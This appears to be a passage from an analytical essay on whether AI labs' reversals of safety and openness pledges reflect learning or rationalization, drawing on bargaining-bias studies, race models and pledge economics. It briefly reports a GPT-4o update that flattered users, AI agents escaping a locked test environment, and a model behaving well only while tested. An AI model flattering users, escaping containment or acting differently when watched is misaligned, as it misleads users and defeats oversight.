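Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 over a traffic accident. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver paid $30,560, an amount that a judge had already set and neither participant knew.

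Before bargaining, each participant guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for coming within $5,000. Each also wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. The two groups differed only in when people learned which side they were on. One group learned it before reading the case, and the other learned it after making both judgments, just before bargaining.

Everyone therefore bargained with the same facts and the same money at stake. Yet participants who knew their side while reading disagreed more about what was fair, and they failed to settle more than four times as often. If self-interest only made people bargain harder, it would not have mattered whether they learned their side before or after reading. The table gives these results and those of a follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), in which some participants had to list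 the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

| Experiment | Condition | Gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | Pairs that failed to settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Learned their side before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| 1995 | Learned their side after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| 1997 | No list of weaknesses | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997 | Listed their own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

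The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people learned their side before reading the case, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. One of their statistical analyses favored no effect, although they considered the replication a success.

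The economist David Autor also objected in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that the participants were inexperienced, the stakes were low, and people may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Later work answers some of these objections. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. In another of their experiments, advisers to buyers and sellers valued a company publicly and then privately, with a bonus for accuracy in the private valuation. The private valuations were skewed in the same direction as the public ones, so the advisers apparently believed what they had said publicly.

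The bias also forms quickly and outlasts the motive for it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a Supreme Court case. Within 40 minutes, more than half of those on the petitioner's side predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under a fifth of those on the other side. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked people for a prediction after they had acted as prosecution or defense, when their only remaining incentive was a payment for being right. The former prosecutors were still 14 percentage points more likely than the former defenders to predict a conviction.

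*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare its district with others whose salaries supported its own position. AI labs have a similar choice of which rival to measure their safety against.

Whether democracies need AI weapons is at least as ambiguous as who caused a traffic accident, and a lab's leaders think about such questions for years with fortunes at stake. But experimenters assign people to sides at random, whereas people choose to work at a lab. Someone who finds military work unacceptable may never join Google, or may leave. A lab's staff can therefore agree because of who joined and stayed, even if nobody's judgment has shifted.

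Writing down the other side's case seems to help more than knowing about the bias does. Babcock and colleagues recount that participants who were told about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. In a study of 468 law students, Stark and Milyavsky (2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*) found that listing the weaknesses in one's own case reduced bias in predictions of the award but not in views of what was fair. A lab that wanted to check its own reasoning could still publish the best case against a change before making it.

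### How much a reversal reveals

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab is learning honestly and that it is rationalizing. The lab then drops a costly pledge and explains that the world has changed. An honest lab might well do this, and a rationalizing lab almost certainly would. The likelihood ratio measures how much the observer should learn from it:

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence if the lab is honest})}{P(\text{evidence if it is rationalizing})}.$$

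Multiplying the earlier odds, here 1 to 1, by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the observer finds | If honest | If rationalizing | Ratio | New probability that the lab is honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It drops a costly pledge and cites new circumstances | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 47% |
| It also revises a belief in a way that costs it money | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
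| It makes no such costly revision | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

The observer's estimate starts at 50% in each row. The reversal barely changes it, because both kinds of lab would probably have made the reversal. A costly revision changes the estimate a lot. Even most honest labs in this example never make one, so finding none is only mild evidence of rationalization.

Five kinds of evidence help distinguish a changed belief from a rationalization better than the reversal does: private records from before the incentive arose, revisions that put the lab at a disadvantage, the views of people without a stake, the timing of the change, and what the new position still rules out. An observer shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios together as if they were independent, because they overlap. A funding round, for instance, affects both when a lab changes its position and how much the change disadvantages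 it.

### Private records from before the incentive

Money can't explain why someone came to hold a belief if they held it before there was any money to be made from it. Sutskever's 2016 email is good evidence of such a belief, because OpenAI had no product and no investors when he wrote that he expected it to share less.

The email gives less support to the claim that OpenAI changed its position because it learned something. OpenAI told the public that its researchers would publish their work, while its research director privately expected this to end as AI advanced. His reason was the danger from careless or malicious developers. That danger can't excuse secrecy meant to keep OpenAI ahead of competitors, which he ranked as the more important reason in 2023.

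Google's financial incentive predated its pledge. The Intercept reported in 2018 that executives had expected Project Maven to grow from about $15 million a year to as much as $250 million. Google gave up that business under pressure from its staff, so some of its leaders may never have shared the belief behind the pledge. If so, they didn't have to change their minds to drop it in 2025.

Hassabis, by contrast, probably did change his views, unless he was deferring to his employer. He had wanted a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind, and in July 2018 he signed a public pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. No private record of when or why his views changed seems to have become public.

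### Revisions that cost the lab something

OpenAI has delayed releases because it thought its models were dangerous, so this concern was not just an excuse for secrecy. It spent six months on safety and alignment work before releasing GPT-4, while others were racing to build a competitor to ChatGPT. In 2025 it postponed the release of its open-weight models to run more safety tests.

OpenAI's view of openness has also moved in both directions, as one would expect if the company were honestly learning. But each move suited its interests at the time. In 2023 OpenAI had the best model and a reason to keep its work secret from rivals. By 2025 developers were adopting free models from other companies, and OpenAI had more to gain by offering its own. It did give something up by doing so, because the larger of its two free models performed about as well as a small reasoning model it was selling.

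In the same post that dropped the weapons pledge, Google tightened another policy. It announced new recommendations on preventing the theft of its models and a plan for dealing with AI that deliberately undermines human control. These measures take work and may slow some releases, but they address a different danger from the one the pledge covered. Google doesn't seem to have tightened any of its rules on military work at the time.

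### People without a stake

If new facts justified a reversal, people who gained nothing from it should have changed their views in the same direction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had no AI product to protect, argued in 2017 that openness might eventually intensify the race to build advanced AI. His argument gives some independent support to the worry in Sutskever's email. But a US government agency reviewed the risks of open-weight models in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. So disinterested people disagreed about giving models away. Bostrom's argument also doesn't obviously require a lab to hide its model's size.

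Many people without a commercial stake changed their views on military matters after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In Finland, support for joining NATO rose from 28% in a January poll for the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat to 76% in a May poll for the broadcaster Yle. That makes it plausible that Google's leaders sincerely changed their minds about defense work. But supporting an alliance doesn't imply wanting companies to drop their limits on AI weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries backed a UN resolution calling for talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and three voted against it.

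In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC criticized Google for replacing a clear promise with vague language. EPIC earns nothing from defense contracts, but it campaigns against surveillance and would probably have objected regardless of what had happened since 2018. The people most worth listening to are those who supported the pledge, have no stake, and later changed their minds.

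### Timing

The GPT-4 report came out less than four months after ChatGPT and less than two months after Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment. OpenAI pointed to no new discovery about the dangers of publishing a model's size or design. The timing and Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons for withholding these details both fit commercial pressure better than new evidence.

Altman's "wrong side of history" remark is harder to judge. He made it 11 days after DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1. Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, quoting TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI was fighting the perception that it was losing ground to Chinese companies and was reportedly preparing one of the largest funding rounds in history. R1 gave OpenAI a commercial reason to become more open, but it was also evidence that secrecy in American labs doesn't keep strong models from spreading.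 Because the incentive and the evidence arrived together, the timing doesn't show which of them prompted the remark.

Google dropped its pledge nearly three years after the invasion of Ukraine and two weeks after a change of government in Washington. Fortune noted that AI companies in the United States had fewer obligations by then, and no longer had to share the results of tests that revealed serious risks. That suggests Google acted when dropping the pledge became politically easier. The delay could also be explained by the years a large company can take to act on a change of mind.

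Direct revenue is a poor explanation. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of its parent company's 2024 revenue. Larger cloud contracts and good relations with the government were probably worth more.

### What the new position still rules out

Someone who has learned that a rule was wrong in some cases can usually name the cases where it was right. A new position that permits everything a person might want to do is more likely to be a rationalization.

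Altman's call for "a different open source strategy" didn't rule anything out, but OpenAI applied a more specific standard that August. Before releasing the open-weight models, it trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and checked that it stayed below the level its safety policy defines as high risk. If OpenAI applies the same standard to later models, it can't release the weights of any that fail, but it runs the test and sets the level itself.

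Quartz reported that Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and consistency with international law and human rights. Google also says it will assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh" the risks. These conditions exclude some projects, such as weapons that international law forbids. But the 2018 list already had a separate entry for anything contrary to international law, so Google must have meant the weapons entry to exclude some lawful work too. Google kept a version of the legal condition and deleted the stricter entry on weapons. It never identified any lawful weapon that it would still refuse to build.

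## The arguments labs give for departing from their pledges

A lab's argument can be sound even if the lab profits from it, so the arguments should be tested separately from the labs' motives. OpenAI defends its stream of products as iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each one. Anthropic defends building frontier models by arguing that a careful lab among the leaders can make the whole field safer. If these arguments are sound, selling products and competing at the frontier may serve the labs' original aims better than holding back would.

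### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of coherent text, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, a decision it called an experiment in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It wasn't sure the decision was right, and it knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model. Seven people wrote the announcement, including three future founders of Anthropic and Sutskever, who later started a company that planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

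In May OpenAI adopted a policy it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and observe how people used each, while outside partners studied the biggest versions privately.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the model released (parameters) | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | About 120 million | No score reported |
| May | About 350 million | 6.07 |
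| August | About 770 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

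By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that this made withholding the model pointless, while others praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about what labs should publish.

In a 2025 statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company said it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it wants to learn from each one. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the staged release was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. In 2026 Altman called the original worry "misplaced" but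 said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

The 2019 documents support Brundage, because they describe releasing models in steps and learning from each. OpenAI's default changed afterwards. It held GPT-2 back until it had some evidence that release was safe, but it now usually releases a model after testing it and corrects problems as they appear. The lack of known misuse doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake. The wait lasted nine months, and nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with such a model.

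### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI set out the fuller argument in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It depends on five premises:

1. Society will adjust better to powerful AI if it arrives gradually.
2. Releasing models teaches things that private testing can't.
3. Lessons from today's models will still apply to much more powerful ones.
4. Releases don't speed up a careless race so much that society loses the time it needs to adjust.
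5. Reaching AGI sooner makes the later stages slower, because less spare compute will be available for a sudden jump.

The argument's least doubtful premise is that gradual change is easier to handle, and few people dispute it. A government can hardly regulate a technology it has never seen, and OpenAI wanted people to work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

### What labs learn from release

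GPT-2's release only modestly supports the argument that labs learn things from releasing a model that they can't learn from testing it. The propaganda study and the detector required access to the model, but that access could be private. OpenAI needed a public release only to learn what ordinary users would do with the model, and it admitted that it couldn't know about every misuse.

A better example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and it began flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had looked good, and a trial with a small share of users had suggested that people liked the update. The problem became obvious only after the full release, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI later said that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off and that it had no specific test for flattery, so a more careful lab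 might have caught the problem before release.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the general case to Sutskever in a November 2025 interview, saying he couldn't think of another engineering discipline that had made its products safer mostly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

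Both are good examples of learning from failures that society can survive. Even so, regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Releasing a model is a much worse way to discover that it can help someone start a pandemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

It's also unclear how far lessons from one model apply to the next. Altman wrote in his 2026 principles that AI's emergent behaviors "will become increasingly difficult to predict". As he said, that is a reason to advance slowly, but it also means that developers can infer less about a new model from its predecessor's good record. A model that can recognize when it is being tested might behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

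Some failures now happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a locked test environment during an internal test, where the public could neither spot the danger nor adapt to it. OpenAI still learns from deployment, and it published lessons from deployment that month in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). But in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Iterative deployment offers little help with this documentation, because a lab has to write it before anyone outside has used the model.

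### ChatGPT and the pace of rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google, which had built comparable language models without releasing them widely, announced its Bard chatbot less than ten weeks later. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

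Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Another lab's release had weakened Anthropic's reason for holding Claude back.

ChatGPT sped up its rivals' launches. Its effect on the underlying technology is harder to establish, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and the cost of frontier models was rising quickly before the launch. Still, investors saw from the launch how much demand there was, and their money pays for later models. One commenter on the LessWrong forum thought ChatGPT had "massively" accelerated the race and made coordination harder.

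OpenAI knew about this danger. It asked forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might affect competitors, and they predicted that delaying it another six months and publicizing it less would reduce how much it sped them up. In the 2023 post, OpenAI also promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", outweighed the benefits. It didn't explain how it would recognize that point. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* described OpenAI as "racing intensely with Anthropic". The two companies' models were 1.3 percentage points apart on a test of expert-level questions, and both companies kept releasing new models.

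### Spare compute and the demand for chips

In its 2023 post, OpenAI defended fast development as well as release. It distinguished the time until AGI arrives from the speed of the "takeoff", meaning the advance from AGI to much more powerful systems. According to the post, many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is computing power that is available for AI but not yet used for it.

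*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, argues that a ban on large training runs would add directly to the overhang of unused compute. Suppose every lab stops training for two years while chip factories and data centers continue to expand. If the compute available for a frontier run grows fivefold a year, the first lab to resume can train a model with 25 times as much compute as the last model before the pause. Without the pause, people would have had an intermediate model to learn from.

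But better chips account for little of this jump. At an improvement of 49% a year, a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much compute after two years. The remaining factor of 11 comes mostly from labs spending more. A pause that also stopped labs from buying more chips would therefore leave a much smaller overhang, so the argument counts mainly against pauses that limit only training.

This makes it awkward that Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion in early 2024 to expand chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* that someone worried about an overhang shouldn't want to vastly increase the supply of chips. Lovely later added that the post had proved right, since OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

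A defender could answer that chips in constant use aren't spare. If each new data center soon produces a somewhat better model, there is no hidden stock of compute, and labs' spending gets closer to the most that anyone is willing to spend. But most of those chips serve customers, and a lab that built an AI able to do research could switch many of them to research almost at once, which is the use that matters most in a takeoff.

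The defense was also weak in 2023, when OpenAI made it. That spring, Anthropic estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs might grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years. If AGI had arrived in 2023, labs would have had enormous room to scale it up. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem at the time, and another suggested that OpenAI was thinking of a ten-year delay, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

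The premise about spare compute has held up worst of the five. When Altman defended "buying huge amounts of compute" in April 2026, he appealed to universal prosperity rather than to that premise. Cheap, plentiful computing may well make people richer, but that is no reason to expect a slower takeoff.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, relies much less on learning from release. It calls for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

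OpenAI also conceded that good alignment might not be enough, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. That position is hard to reconcile with releasing a system and correcting it later, since people may be unable to correct an AI they no longer control.

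In 2023 OpenAI had already suggested that the most advanced labs might need to limit the growth of their compute and get independent review before training. Its *AI progress and recommendations* later added that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. The November proposal goes further by making proof of safety a condition of progress. But as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, the proposal names neither the first threshold nor the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

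### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 on the opposite plan. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. Its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever said the company would "not do anything else up until then", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

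By the interview with Patel in November 2025, he was less certain. Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in avoiding the market, because a company in the "rat race" has to make difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because he now saw more value in letting the world see powerful AI. He argued that people can't imagine such systems from essays and have to see them in action. He expected governments and rival companies to take safety more seriously once they did.

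Sutskever added that even the original plan would have ended with a gradual release. So the disagreement with OpenAI was always partly about how capable the first public system should be.

His change of mind is better evidence for gradual release than OpenAI's own arguments, because SSI had no products to defend. He wasn't wholly disinterested, though, since SSI had raised $3 billion by then and its investors will eventually want revenue. His reason also doesn't fully justify OpenAI's policy. If the aim is to show people what AI can do, a public demonstration might be enough, without selling the model to millions of customers.

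So far, SSI has not acted on his change of opinion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that by November 25, 2026, SSI had raised about $8 billion and published no model, product or paper. It put the chance of any public release or announcement that year at 3%.

### Anthropic's case for leading

Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier also has five parts:

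1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful lab builds it.
2. Important safety research needs frontier models.
3. A lab needs a place among the leaders to influence other companies and governments.
4. If it adopts good standards, they will spread.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm from making AI advance faster.

Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted this passage and replied that the real risk was a few rich and powerful people monopolizing the technology. It isn't clear that having a careful lab at the frontier reduces that risk.

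Anthropic has argued that AI would advance with or without it. That is probably true, but its founders' earlier work was part of that advance and helped determine its speed. Several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data, and *Core views* credits their team with leading the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. They did this partly for safety, because they wanted models that could read and write so that researchers could study how AI engages with human values.

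The argument that safety research requires frontier models is more convincing. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. Paying to use another company's model isn't enough, because they have to be able to inspect and retrain it. In *The Checklist*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman concluded that the company's safety work depends on keeping up with frontier technology.

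Outsiders can now do more of this work than they could in 2023, because anyone can download and retrain models perhaps half a year behind the frontier. That lag is a serious handicap for studying a new danger, but not for improving a general method. The research premise also doesn't require a lab to sell its models. Anthropic studied Claude privately in 2022, although a lab that kept its models private would now need someone else to pay for its compute.

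### The record of the race to the top

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped to push its own staff to develop safeguards, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, build agreement about the risks, and work with governments on safeguards that no company could manage alone. In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true and the last two mostly had not.

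OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. OpenAI's first version included a rule against further development of models whose risk remained critical despite safeguards. Anthropic also found that some companies had adopted bioweapon filters like its own. These filters screen what users ask and what the model answers, so those companies changed their products as well as their policy documents.

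Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. These require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a company can publish a framework without accepting strict limits, and California's law sets no level of risk at which a lab must stop.

The pause pledge has fared worse. Anthropic withdrew its general pledge after ambiguous test results left it with only a weak case for persuading rivals and governments to act together. By then OpenAI had adopted an exception for rivals' conduct, six months after Anthropic widened its own. Whether or not OpenAI was copying Anthropic, a respected lab's example can make a loophole credible as easily as it can a safeguard.

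It's hard to know how much of the good influence depended on Anthropic's position at the frontier. The nonprofit now called METR, which had no frontier model, published its own case for such policies in the same month as Anthropic. A lab's example probably carried more weight with other labs than a nonprofit's proposal. But Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was generally weaker than GPT-4. That suggests a lab needs to be close to the frontier to spread good standards, but doesn't have to lead.

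### When a new lab makes things worse

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without a new lab. The lab has a 30% chance of leading the field, and if it leads, the risk is 10%. Otherwise the risk stays at 20%. Before counting any effect on the speed of the race, the average risk with the new lab is

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 17\%.$$

The new lab lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. But if its entry adds more than 3 points in every case, for example by leaving everyone less time for safety research, it makes things worse even though it really is the safest lab. In general, if $p$ is its chance of leading, $r_0$ is the risk without it, $r_1$ is the risk when it leads, and $x$ is the risk its entry adds, the new lab helps only if

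$$p(r_0-r_1) > x.$$

The table varies the example. The last column gives the most that the race can add to the risk before entry does harm.

| Change to the example | Risk without the lab | Risk with it, before added racing | Most that racing can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| Its chance of leading is 10% | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| The risk when it leads is 15% | 20% | 18.5% | 1.5 points |
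| Its standards spread, so the risk is 18% when a rival leads | 20% | 15.6% | 4.4 points |
| It hires careful staff away from rivals, so the risk is 22% when a rival leads | 20% | 18.4% | 1.6 points |
| Rivals are nearly as careful from the start | 12% | 11.4% | 0.6 points |

The case for a new lab depends heavily on its effect if it doesn't lead, which is the most likely outcome here. Anthropic probably had both good and bad effects. Its standards spread, but its founders' departure left OpenAI with fewer senior people to argue for caution.

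The last row is awkward for the race-to-the-top argument. If rivals adopt a careful lab's standards and would keep them without it, that lab has much less reason to stay ahead. A small acceleration would then be enough to make its presence harmful. Anthropic could reply that rivals would relax their standards if it stopped competing, which is plausible but hard to test.

Nobody has measured how much risk Anthropic's entry added. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) blames Anthropic's split from OpenAI for a race-like dynamic to build ever more powerful models. Google, xAI and the Chinese labs would have competed anyway, so Anthropic can't account for the whole race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with a skill spread and enmity of 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, while a sixth raises it from 80% to 83%. The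 teams in the model are all equally careless, so these figures don't estimate Anthropic's effect, but they show how one more competitor could cancel a 3-point benefit.

### An argument that every lab can use

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI. Each group could tell itself that a safer lab should enter the race. Suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and the founders of five new labs each believe their lab would cut it to 10% if it led. If the new labs are no safer than the others, and each adds 1 percentage point by speeding up the race, together they raise the risk to 25% while every founder still thinks they helped.

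A lab's argument for departing from a pledge can be true even if other labs misuse the same argument. Outsiders can't rely on sincerity to tell the labs apart, because every lab making the argument could be sincere. They need evidence that distinguishes the careful lab from the others, such as delays that hurt its business or safeguards that independent reviewers can examine.

The writer Scott Alexander raised a related problem in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his 2023 response to OpenAI's post. He imagined an oil company that took climate change seriously, kept pumping oil, and promised to do everything right at some indefinite later point. He wondered whether its leaders, even if honest, would wait for a final proof of crisis that never came. The leadership argument has the same weakness, because a lab can always say that its rivals are close and that it needs the next model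 for safety research.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, not years or decades, but said it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". On this view, governments should slow all labs down, and a careful lab should compete until they do. This position is consistent as long as the lab's competing doesn't make it harder for governments to act.

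Leaving the race is also a different decision from entering it. Suppose a lab's entry added 4 points of risk but reduced risk by 3 points in other ways, raising the total from 20% to 21%. The lab should have stayed out. But if 3 of the 4 added points are permanent, because the lab has already spurred its rivals, leaving would remove only 1 point and forfeit the 3-point reduction. The risk would rise to 23%, so the lab should now stay. This reasoning is valid, but a lab can use it to justify staying in a race it was wrong to join.

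The labs have also named conditions for stopping. *Core views* said that if safety proved essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic would try to alert the world. Anthropic promised to assume this might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise. It later turned part of this into a rule with its pause pledge, but then withdrew the pledge. OpenAI's proposed limits could become a stopping point if labs agreed on the thresholds and who would enforce them.

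When Altman called for those limits, Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it was a pity nobody could do something about it. The joke is a little unfair, since OpenAI had paused its training that autumn and Anthropic had just announced its six-week delay, so both companies can evidently slow down. But neither has published its estimate of how much its participation speeds up the race, or how large that effect would have to be for it to stop competing.

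## Whether the pledges were ever meant to bind

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival was about to reach AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has broken that promise, partly because of how the promise is worded.

People who call a pledge broken may mean that the lab did something the pledge ruled out, that its leaders never intended to keep the pledge, or that other people relied on an assurance the lab had given them. Each charge needs different evidence. A lab can reserve the right to change a policy while its staff tell recruits that the policy is firm. A founder can also sincerely make a promise that is too vague for anyone to show he broke it.

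### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI never defined which values or how much caution a rival would need to qualify for its help. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as an example of what a typical trigger "might be". It also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to negotiate terms before OpenAI owed it any particular help.

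The promise also covers only a project that comes close to AGI "before we do", so it binds OpenAI only if its leaders believe a rival is ahead. In a close race, they may never believe that.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the help OpenAI pledged. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, April 2026) described its models as "very clearly the frontier". OpenAI could still answer that Anthropic isn't ahead, isn't within two years of AGI, or has the wrong values. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and it seems never to have published an assessment of whether a rival meets the pledge's conditions.

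The clause's standing became less clear when Altman left it out of his April 2026 principles. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then resume its own work, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing with the other project. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said these principles guided its work, though the Charter was still on its website.

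OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI, so the promise had no expiry date. Altman also pledged in April to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the new principles replaced the clause, he should have explained why, and if they didn't, the clause still binds OpenAI, at least morally.

### When a promise is cheap talk

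Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by contradicting it later. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Two drivers who both want to avoid a collision, for example, have good reason to believe each other's signals. But a lab that wants recruits and light regulation benefits from a reputation for caution whether or not it is cautious.

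Suppose a pledge brings a lab goodwill worth $B$, and there is a probability $q$ that the lab will have to honor it. Honoring it would cost $K$, and breaking it would cost $L$ in lost reputation or legal penalties. The lab would choose whichever was cheaper, so it gains from making the pledge if

$$B > q \times \min(K, L).$$

Suppose a pledge earns a lab goodwill worth 10. A careful lab would lose only 5 by honoring the pledge, because it would want to stop anyway, but a lab determined to race would lose 200.

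| Chance that the pledge falls due | Cost of breaking it | Expected cost to the careful lab | Expected cost to the racing lab | Who makes the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50 | 1.5 | 15 | Only the careful lab |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 5% | 50 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Both |

Outsiders learn something from the pledge only in the first row. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause resembles the last row. Even if openly breaking the promise would damage OpenAI's reputation, the company can avoid both that damage and the obligation to stop and assist by deciding that the trigger hasn't occurred.

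### What a court could enforce

OpenAI's Charter is only a statement on its website. It is not a certificate of incorporation, the document a company files with a state in order to exist, which American lawyers often call a "charter". A contract normally requires each side to give something, and no rival gave OpenAI anything for its promise to help. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but a rival could hardly rely on help whose terms it still had to negotiate. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is ordinarily a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but humanity can't sue OpenAI for breaching it.

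A certificate of incorporation has legal force because directors may not act outside it. But they can usually amend it, so the protection depends on whose consent they need. OpenAI's founding certificate stated that its technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". The words "seek to" leave the directors a lot of discretion. The statement that OpenAI was not "organized for the private gain of any person" is much firmer.

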